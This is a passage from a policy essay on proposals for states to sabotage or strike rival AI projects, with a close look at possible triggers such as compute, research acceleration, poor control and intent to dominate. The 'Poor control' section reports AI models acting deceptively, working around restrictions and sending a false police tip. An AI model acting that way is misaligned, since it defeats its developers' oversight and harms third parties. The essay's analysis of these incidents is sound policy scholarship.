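They also expect threats to bring about inspection, because governments seldom open their projects to foreigners without a strong reason. The MIRI essay had already pointed out that this reasoning is circular. A state needs inspection to learn whether its rival has met the condition for an attack, but it can get inspection only by threatening to attack when that condition is met. It could avoid this problem by making threats unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspection. The essay calls this blackmail,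 and American officials would surely call it that too if China did it to them. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add inspection later. That reduces the problem, but governments would still have to make their earliest threats when their evidence was weakest.

Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that full automation of AI research is recognisable, and that under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If the process turned out to be faster, inspection would allow states to agree on an earlier trigger.

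They also argue that a threat need not be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do.

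But courts decide what "reasonable" means, while under MAIM each state judges for itself. A national blackout is also public, unlike a company's gradual replacement of its researchers with its own models. A government likes its own threats to be vague because that keeps its options open, but as a target it would want to know exactly which projects its companies could pursue without provoking an attack. If the United States claimed the right to be vague, it would have to accept the same vagueness from China.

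### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the vagueness Hendrycks and Khoja admire in American threats could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

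Hendrycks and Khoja reply that retaliation is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. They argue that MAIM works if a state expects its project to fail, and that a state can expect this without knowing who the saboteur will be. They are right that an anonymous threat can discourage an investment. But the saboteur must still be willing to act, and anonymity protects it less as its attacks escalate, because a state can hardly bomb a data centre in secret.

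*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a harder problem. A state that halts its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well try. Suppose that, compared with stopping, a government would gain 100 if its project succeeded and lose 5 if saboteurs ruined it. Racing is then the better bet unless sabotage works more than about 95 per cent of the time. If the rival also threatened a punishment that raised the loss to 100, any chance of failure above 50 per cent would make stopping the better choice.

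Sabotage is unlikely to be 95 per cent reliable. According to the MIRI essay, developers could restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the small sample of tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. A government that wanted its threat to work would therefore feel pressure to threaten punishment as well, against targets unrelated to AI.

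Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Rivals could steer that state towards less risky methods by attaching the heaviest threats to recursion, and it would have to divert money from research to defence. They doubt that any state would press on at all costs against such a response. This claim is more modest than the original one, that no power would dare to make the attempt.

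Better defences could also rule out the milder forms of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to protect important AI projects much better in future, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems that find and repair software flaws. If neither hackers nor saboteurs could get in, governments could attack only with missiles. A government might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its best model there, and risk a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect giant data centres to become unnecessary eventually, as algorithms improve and training can be spread across many sites.

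Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defences against all these attacks would take a long time to build and would set the builder back in the race. This may be true today, but an AI system that could repair its owner's software would make defence easier just as the project became more alarming. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that MAIM would last indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater.

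### Sabotage as a move in a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root of RAND (2026), formally models some of these incentives as a race between the United States and China. The simplest version is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Dipert used, with sabotage in place of attack. Growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon also start from this game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

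Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them reward and punish each other later. Conditions in which the countries could cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading appear only when Root includes dangers that both share and that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

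Hendrycks and Khoja treat sabotage in MAIM as a response to a rival's bid for dominance, while in Root's basic game states are tempted to sabotage each other, which ruins cooperation. Payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum help show why this difference matters. Their players choose whether to race, and the numbers rank the outcomes for one player. The last column is an invented variation in which a state that holds back can reliably sabotage a rival that races.

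| Outcome for one state | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | With reliable sabotage (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 2 |

According to the case for racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign racing a lower value because it is dangerous and because a leader might not keep its lead. A state then gains nothing by racing alone, but it should still race if it expects its rival to. If sabotage is reliable, the state does better by holding back whether or not its rival races, which is the result MAIM's proposers want.

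The values in the last column depend on saboteurs attacking only states that are really racing. But a state that holds back could be sabotaged anyway, because its rival misread the evidence or saw a chance to get ahead. Holding back is then worth less than 3, and if such attacks are common enough, the players face Root's game again. A self-judging norm makes such attacks more likely, since a state that sabotages for advantage can always say that it saw a bid for dominance.

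### Is the fear of domination justified?

The first step in MAIM's argument is that a rival with superintelligence could dominate a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, thinks that it could not. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon notes that North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

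He concludes that the chance of a decisive advantage is too small to justify preemptive attacks. If AI could do whatever physics allows, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. A government that would bomb a rival's laboratory because the danger is unlimited should therefore be equally afraid of its own laboratories.

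Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own ends. His argument weakens the case for attacking a state over its lead in AI, but does little to weaken the case for stopping a project that is about to escape control.

Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe, even if Fearon is right about the weapons. He describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the targets, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. A government will want to combine them, but it cannot get the most out of both protection and reassurance, because reassuring a rival may mean staying vulnerable to it. Mueller adds that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's more valuable one. Two states could therefore accept the same rule and make the same threats while only the leader had much to fear from them. China might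 also not want to attack if it expected to copy American advances and put them to better use.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over attempts to restrict the pace of AI. Such a promise easily passes role reversal, since each state gives up an attack that it would hate to suffer.

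Mazarr admits that distrust would limit what such promises could achieve. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the rest. He would rely on better safety research and a society prepared for accidents to guard against loss of control, but if those failed, other states would still be bound by their promise not to intervene.

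## Whose AI projects would the rule reach if it were applied evenly?

American officials who consider the strike rule usually have a Chinese laboratory in mind. If the rule named no targets, it would apply to whichever project met the trigger first. At the end of 2026 that would usually be an American one, because American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models. Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States is months ahead of China, as the Chinese news site Guancha notes.

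Which company the rule reaches first depends on what the trigger measures. It could measure the computing power a project uses, how much AI has sped up its research, how poorly its developers control their systems, or whether its owner means to dominate others.

### Training compute

The easiest trigger to state exactly is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California's AI law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. A strike rule with this trigger would therefore not cover much of the work of one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

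Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish drew a similar lesson for regulators, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this limit alone had left a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the regulators' reach. Since June Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10²⁵, a tenth as high. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do, but a company can more easily support a rule that works against it when the penalty is only paperwork.

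Any fixed limit also goes out of date as methods improve. In a LessWrong discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that better methods would now let a developer build an equal model with a third of that. A limit of 2 × 10²⁶ would cover the first model but not the second, though the two would be equally dangerous. Another commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than the designers of one proposed international agreement had assumed.

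Copying has the same effect. CNAS says that American export controls have left China short of computing power, and accuses Chinese developers of "adversarial distillation", which means getting unauthorised access to American models and extracting their abilities. A developer who does this needs far fewer operations to gain those abilities than the original developer did. A compute limit would therefore reach the American original before the Chinese copy.

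The trigger could instead be the amount of hardware a company or country holds, as in the MIRI essay's proposal to draw the line at large concentrations of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Most of the rest belonged to companies such as Google and Meta, which also use their chips for many purposes other than frontier models. Such a trigger would still reach American companies first, but many of the data centers it exposed to strikes would have nothing to do with superintelligence.

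### AI that speeds up AI research

MAIM's proposers would reserve the heaviest threats for AI that does AI research on its own. A state that waited for full automation might wait too long, so a practical trigger would need to come earlier. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a trigger. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly explain the difference.

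METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's progress, using data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

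A trigger set at twice the old pace would fall inside that range. A government could correctly quote METR's 2.9 to justify an attack or its 1.1 to justify waiting. People who repeat the finding also tend to leave out the ranges. AP (2026), for example, reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought it had already done so. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That is a sensible way for a company to decide when to take more precautions, since it loses little by acting early. In a strike rule, the same clause would let a foreign government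 bomb a data centre because of its owner's forecast about future models.

A project can also cross such a line without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A rule that used this threshold as its trigger would have permitted an attack on systems that both the company and its outside reviewer considered fairly safe.

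Anthropic would probably be the first target under this trigger, partly because it gave METR's evaluators access. OpenAI may be moving just as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict unseen text. The error measure fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than it had between 2022 and then. OpenAI measured this on its own computer code, so no foreign agency could easily repeat the test. A Chinese company that had automated just as much of its research, but published nothing and gave evaluators no access, would be much harder to accuse.

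A government that watched only released products would have underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence for it looks much stronger once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A state that relied on this trigger would therefore have strong reasons to spy on laboratories, and its rivals would have equally strong reasons to keep it out.

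### Poor control

If the danger is that developers will lose control of their systems, the trigger for a strike should depend on how well they control them now. In the autumn of 2026, two American companies provided evidence of trouble controlling their own systems. One was OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

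On 9 October Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. The company called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

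A government looking for proof of poor control would find it in these incidents, which the companies disclosed voluntarily or confirmed. Yet both companies responded roughly as a safety regulator would want. OpenAI did not release the model, and Anthropic restricted its tests. If the trigger counts only failures, it will penalize developers who look for failures and admit them. Suppose two laboratories, one in each country, each have ten such incidents in a year, and one publishes all ten while the other publishes none. A trigger of five known incidents would permit a strike only on the laboratory that published its incidents.

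The obvious repair is to count how a company responds to a failure, so that catching and fixing a problem weighs in its favour. This would help, but the attacker would decide whether the fix was good enough. Openness already puts companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing his company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. McCandlish also conceded that Anthropic's disclosures put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both thought disclosure was worthwhile, but they were considering commercial competition, not the risk of a foreign military strike.

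If laboratories responded to the rule by publishing less, foreign governments and the public at home would know less about which projects were dangerous. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and report incidents. Such a plan would be hard to defend to a government that feared the reports would be used to choose targets. Of the possible triggers for a strike, poor control is the closest to the danger that threatens everyone, but it also depends most on the cooperation of the people who could be attacked.

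### Intent to dominate

The United States and China have both stated that they aim to lead the world in AI. In January 2025 an executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and making China the main centre of AI innovation.

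If official statements count as evidence, the United States meets this trigger first, because it uses the word "dominance" and is ahead. An American official could reply that the word refers to markets and technical standards, and that nobody in Washington plans to subjugate China. That is a reasonable reading of a document meant largely for American voters and companies. But American analysts seldom read Chinese plans for world leadership so generously, and under an evenly applied rule, China's 2017 goal should be read the same way.

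Companies also talk about winning, usually for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's securities filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not. An investor would see this as a business strategy, but a foreign intelligence officer might cite the same passage as evidence of a bid for dominance through an "intelligence recursion".

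An accused state would find it hard to prove that it had no such intention. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. They identify two obstacles. First, a promise that binds the country today may no longer bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, because penalties that look large now may look trivial then. Second, the people in charge may change, or the same people may change their aims once dominance is within reach. A foreign government could therefore believe an American president's assurances and still fear what the next president would do.

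Patell and Guest do not consider reassuring a rival hopeless. Partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from attacking if it doubts that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve that dominance, or that Washington would use it to destroy the rival's government. The United States could make public promises, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its models' behaviour. But public promises are weak evidence, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it.

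### The same laboratories seen from Beijing and Washington

Patell and Guest, like Mueller, think that fear of a decisive American advantage could matter even if the advantage is impossible. They warn that foreign governments might consider preventive action if they came to expect such an advantage, and that some might even risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to their country's survival.

Chinese officials may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. The US Defense Department has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. After Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked its abilities to American state power. Researchers who made that link for a program that plays a board game are unlikely to treat a model that writes most of its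 owner's code as a private matter.

Chinese readers can follow the American laboratories fairly closely. The day after Kaplan published his figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. It said the November model was markedly better than the strongest model the company had released. Anthropic shared the data to help companies slow down together, but the Chinese headline said it had exposed three generations of extremely powerful internal models.

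Worried officials in each capital could interpret such facts in opposite ways. The readings below are plausible inferences and not official statements.

| Fact | As Beijing might read it | As Washington might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has stronger models than it sells | The United States is hiding the true size of its lead | A careful company is holding back its most powerful systems |
| Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence | Americans are concealing the most alarming facts | The company is denying its rivals a short cut |
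| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | American developers are building systems they cannot control | Safety testing works |
| American laboratories have military contracts | The laboratories belong to the American war machine | The Pentagon buys software as it buys everything else |
| Chinese companies give away powerful models | China shares its technology and dominates nobody | The Communist Party is spreading systems it can exploit |

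The last reading in Washington's column is close to what some American analysts have written. In its September 2026 newsletter, CNAS described a report in which Daniel Remler argues that Chinese frontier systems threaten American national security however far behind they are. CNAS also linked to a commentary that advised the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers. On this view, a Chinese project can be dangerous without being ahead, because of the government behind it and because anyone can download the result.

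Chinese commentators responded to Stokes's study with a different idea of what makes a project dangerous. Guancha's headline called the proposal reckless in the extreme, and its article said the proposal used an imagined technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It wrote that technological competition is not grounds for declaring war. It conceded that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that openly discussing such strikes is itself harmful. According to the article, China has always held that humans must keep control of military AI and that nobody should turn technology into a weapon.

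Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. According to Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, he argued that AGI will be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet, and that nobody calls the internet a weapon. He thought the proposal showed that the United States was growing impatient in its contest with China. Peng is right that bombing an AI data centre would destroy far more civilian value than bombing a missile factory. But states also fight over the internet, and a general-purpose technology can alarm a rival because it has so many military uses. If applied evenly, his argument would also count against any Chinese attempt to treat American AGI as a weapon.

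These reactions come from the Chinese press, so they are a poor guide to what the Chinese leadership would do if it believed an American company was about to build superintelligence. But they do show that each side already has a preferred trigger for the rule. American analysts emphasise Party control, copied technology and the spread of Chinese models, while Chinese commentators emphasise militarisation and the American wish to stay on top. Neither list of dangers names a country, but each describes the other country much better than its own.

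### When the accuser is also the judge

A self-judging strike rule would let each government choose among these triggers after it knew whose project met them. An American government could emphasise the owner's intentions when judging China and good safety engineering when judging Anthropic. A Chinese government could reverse the emphasis. Hare's requirement that a condition count from both sides rules this out, but under a self-judging rule no one except the government itself could enforce that requirement.

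Bias can also enter when both governments use the same trigger and the same evidence. Suppose a report of unusual activity at a data centre is nine times as likely to appear if the project is dangerous as if it is safe. If an analyst initially gives a rival's project a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the report should raise his estimate to about 69 per cent. If he gives a project at home a 2 per cent chance, the same report should raise it to only about 16 per cent. With a trigger set at 50 per cent, only the rival's project qualifies for an attack. The analyst has reasoned honestly and correctly from the report, and the results differ only because he trusted his own country more beforehand. An analyst in the rival country would likewise start by trusting his own.

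Psychologists have tested whether people apply such double standards to the conduct of states. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, American college students rated actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken. They judged the actions more favourably when told that the United States had taken them. Tarrant and colleagues reported in *Social Identity and Perceptions of Torture* (2012) that participants thought torture more justified when their own side carried it out than when another group did.

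Neither experiment concerned preventive strikes, and Oskamp's students may have had reasons for their answers. Someone who believes that his government has better aims than its rival does not regard the two governments' acts as exactly alike. The difficulty with a self-judging rule is that citizens of both countries can hold this belief and act on it.

People may even disagree about what happened. In a study published in 1954, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students the same film of a rough football game between their teams. The 49 Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while the 48 Dartmouth students counted 4.3. The two groups nearly agreed about the Princeton team, at 4.2 and 4.4. A film of a game is much clearer evidence than a satellite image of a data centre, and the students had no stake in the result beyond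 loyalty.

An experiment on legal bargaining suggests that the bias sets in as people read the evidence, if they already know which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of participants the papers from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When participants knew their role before reading the papers, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Governments are in the same position as the first group, because they always know which side they are on before they see the intelligence.

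Officials are not students, and intelligence agencies employ people to challenge each other's conclusions. But those people work for one government, and much of their evidence would stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem even where the developer cooperated. Anthropic invited the evaluators in, then removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the public version to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least tell readers about the removal. It also said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

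A government that had stolen such evidence would want to keep both the evidence and its methods secret. Other states would have to take its word that a trigger had been met, and the accused state, unable to see the evidence, could not point out mistakes in it. Even an honest government would lose outside criticism, which is most useful when everyone making the decision has the same reasons to be afraid.

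Money would add to the bias. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Companies with commitments of that size would gain a great deal if a foreign competitor lost its main data centre, and so would the governments that tax them and rely on their products. Most engineers who understand frontier models well enough to judge whether a foreign project is dangerous work for its competitors, and a government could hardly assess the threat without their advice. Even if they gave it honestly, they might find it easier to believe that a rival was reckless than that they were.

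A possible commercial motive would also cast doubt on a strike carried out for safety. If the United States destroyed a Chinese laboratory because its system really was escaping control, American companies would still profit, and China could tell the rest of the world that profit was the motive. The attacker could try to remove this suspicion by pausing its own companies' work until the target had rebuilt. No proposal for strikes described so far includes such a condition, which makes it harder for a target to believe that the attack was about safety.

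### Bias in every rule of self-defence

A supporter of the strike rule can answer that states judge their own case whenever they claim self-defence, not only when AI is involved. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state respond to an armed attack before the Security Council has acted, so the victim initially decides whether an attack has occurred. Governments have invented or exaggerated attacks to justify wars, and their citizens have often believed them, but few people conclude from this that states should have no right to defend themselves.

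The reply is partly right. If bias alone were an objection to the strike rule, it would also be an objection to self-defence. But an armed attack usually leaves craters, casualties and wreckage that other governments can examine, so a false claim of self-defence carries some risk of exposure. A false claim that an AI system would later have escaped control carries almost no such risk, especially once bombs have destroyed the system. Biased governments would also have many more occasions to use the strike rule, because a state can claim self-defence only when something has happened, whereas some AI project will always be in the lead and some laboratory will always have had an alarming test result.

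A better argument for the rule is that the builders are biased too. A government that lets its companies train ever stronger models is judging its own case, and the companies stand to make fortunes if it is lenient. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold months before the company said that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A general ban on strikes lets the people who profit from the risk decide how much of it foreigners must bear, and their mistakes could harm every country.

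For that reason, the builder alone should not judge whether its project is dangerous, but it does not follow that a rival should. A rival has as much to gain from finding danger as the builder has from denying it. If both were in charge, the builder could keep building and the rival could keep striking, each on its own assessment, and their errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

Some triggers also leave more room for bias than others. Inspectors could settle a dispute about training compute, but they would have more trouble with the pace of research, where METR's estimate of the acceleration at a single cooperative company ranged from almost none to nearly threefold. Intent to dominate leaves the most room, because each government would have to guess what the other intends. But a compute limit is easy to check partly because it ignores how capable or well controlled a model is, and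 Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap between what inspectors can count and what governments fear is growing.

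## Could limits on who may strike, or who decides, rescue the rule?

The builder of an AI system and the builder's rivals all have reasons to misjudge how dangerous the system is, so supporters of strikes might try to narrow the rule. They could limit which states may strike or which may be struck. They could also let any state propose a strike but leave the decision to others.

### Strikes only on rogue states

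Luban rejected a general doctrine of preventive war because it would permit too many wars, but he accepts a restricted one that permits a first attack on a rogue state. By this he means a state whose policies and record make it very likely that it is arming in order to attack. His criteria are militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a history of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that there is almost no difference between preventive and preemptive war against such a state, because its attack can be nearly certain even if nobody knows when it will come.

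To keep the doctrine narrow, Luban would allow only the likely victim to strike. Iraq under Saddam Hussein looked to him like a rogue state, but the weapons people feared would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel. Those countries might have had a case for war, but the United States and Britain did not. Luban also requires that the danger be an armed attack that violates the basic rights of the victim's people. If a threat to prosperity were enough, he points out, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off the raw materials Japan's economy depended on.

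Luban also warns against adding up small risks over time. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any year, and a government treats an 80 per cent chance as near certainty. The cumulative chance passes 80 per cent after a little over 15 years. But a 10 per cent annual chance suggests that the state doesn't now intend to attack, and that the risk comes mostly from possible accidents and changes of mind. Luban wants evidence of what the state is planning. By the same reasoning, a government that saw a small yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack could not call the attack nearly certain just because the risk adds up over many years.

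John Rawls used a similar idea in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He called a regime an outlaw state if it considers its own rational interests reason enough for war, whether or not it could justify the war to others on fair terms. Well-ordered peoples, a group that includes liberal democracies, may fight such a state if they sincerely and reasonably believe that its expansionist policies seriously endanger them. Dipert notes that Rawls was careful not to require an actual attack. Luban's rogue states differ slightly from Rawls's outlaw states in that they must have the means to threaten others and may fight for an ideology that doesn't serve their interests.

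### Two AI powers and no obvious rogue

Neither doctrine fits the AI race well. Officials in Beijing could cite the invasion of Iraq and the attacks on Iran as evidence of an American history of violence, and officials in Washington could cite China's military build-up and its threats against Taiwan. Luban had more extreme cases in mind, such as Hitler's Germany. If the United States loosened his criteria enough to cover China, China could probably use the looser criteria against the United States. The word "rogue" doesn't name a country, but like any other tailored description, it passes Hare's test only if each government would accept the other's use of it.

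Luban's conditions also exclude much of what people fear from AI. If a lead in AI made one country far richer and more influential, its rivals would lose prosperity and standing, but they would not have been attacked. The conditions exclude loss of control because Luban limits the doctrine to harm that the target intends. Without that limit, he argues, a state could attack its neighbour for letting factories release poisons across the border, or for emitting greenhouse gases. A laboratory that carelessly lets an AI system escape is more like a polluter than an aggressor.

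A supporter of strikes could fairly treat AI differently from greenhouse gases, because greenhouse gases leave decades for diplomacy and an escaped AI system might not. But if the size and speed of the danger justify the strike, there is no reason to restrict strikes to rogue states, because a peaceful democracy could lose control of the same system. Allowing only likely victims to strike would exclude no one, since everyone would be a likely victim.

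AI models that anyone can download raise a harder case. Luban would allow preventive war against a state that was going to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. He hesitates over states that merely fail to control dangerous people or materials, because a rule permitting war against them would have let the United States conquer Russia over its black market in uranium. A government that lets its companies publish a powerful model hasn't chosen to give it to the terrorists who might misuse it. Luban wants to keep the doctrine as narrow as possible, which counts against striking that government.

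Rawls describes an outlaw state as one that treats its own interests as a sufficient reason for war. A state that would bomb a foreign laboratory to protect its lead in AI meets that description.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States do sometimes accept rules that put them at a disadvantage. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others from acquiring them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state, without naming any, as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Nearly every state joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

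The members without nuclear weapons received several things in return. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help with it. It commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors check a state's neighbours as well as the state itself, which reassures governments that might otherwise build a bomb for fear that a neighbour would. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept their promise to disarm, but few have left.

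A similar bargain for AI might let the United States and China keep their frontier laboratories while other states agreed not to build their own. In exchange, the other states could get cheap access to the models, a share of the wealth and a promise by both powers to limit their own work. A government could test the bargain by asking whether it would accept these terms if it had no laboratory, and it might well accept them.

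The treaty is a poor precedent for strikes, however. It limits which states may own nuclear weapons but gives no state a right to bomb one that cheats. Inspectors report to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. The treaty also puts its main burden on states that had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas a limit on frontier AI would fall first on the two strongest powers. Every member also chose to join the treaty. A rule that reserved strikes for the United States and its allies would make China a target without offering it anything.

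### Privileges for democracies

Some theorists would trust liberal democracies more than other states with preventive force. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) describes standards proposed by the political scientist Michael Doyle, who would judge a threat partly by the ideology and regime of the state that poses it, and who discounts the danger liberal states pose to each other. Banta also cites Christian Reus-Smit's *Liberal Hierarchy and the License to Use Force* (2005) for the fear that the harm from a return to hierarchy among states would outweigh any short-lived benefit. Peter Sutch objects that special rights for some states would undermine the legal equality of states, which exists chiefly to limit war.

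Supporters can answer that a free press, independent courts and opposition parties make it harder for a democracy to attack on false evidence. This is probably true on average, although these institutions did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. The privilege would also work badly for AI in particular. The United States is a democracy and its companies lead the field, so a rule that exempted democracies would protect the world's most advanced laboratories, even though elections don't make a company's systems any easier to control. China would also have good reason to see the rule as a military alliance against it.

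### Making states answer for their claims

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted somebody other than the attacker to judge the case. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argued that preventive war could be justified only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attack and also avoid unacceptable risks from doing nothing. They were thinking mainly of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Their scheme works as follows:

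1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of states. Without the contract it cannot get authorisation.
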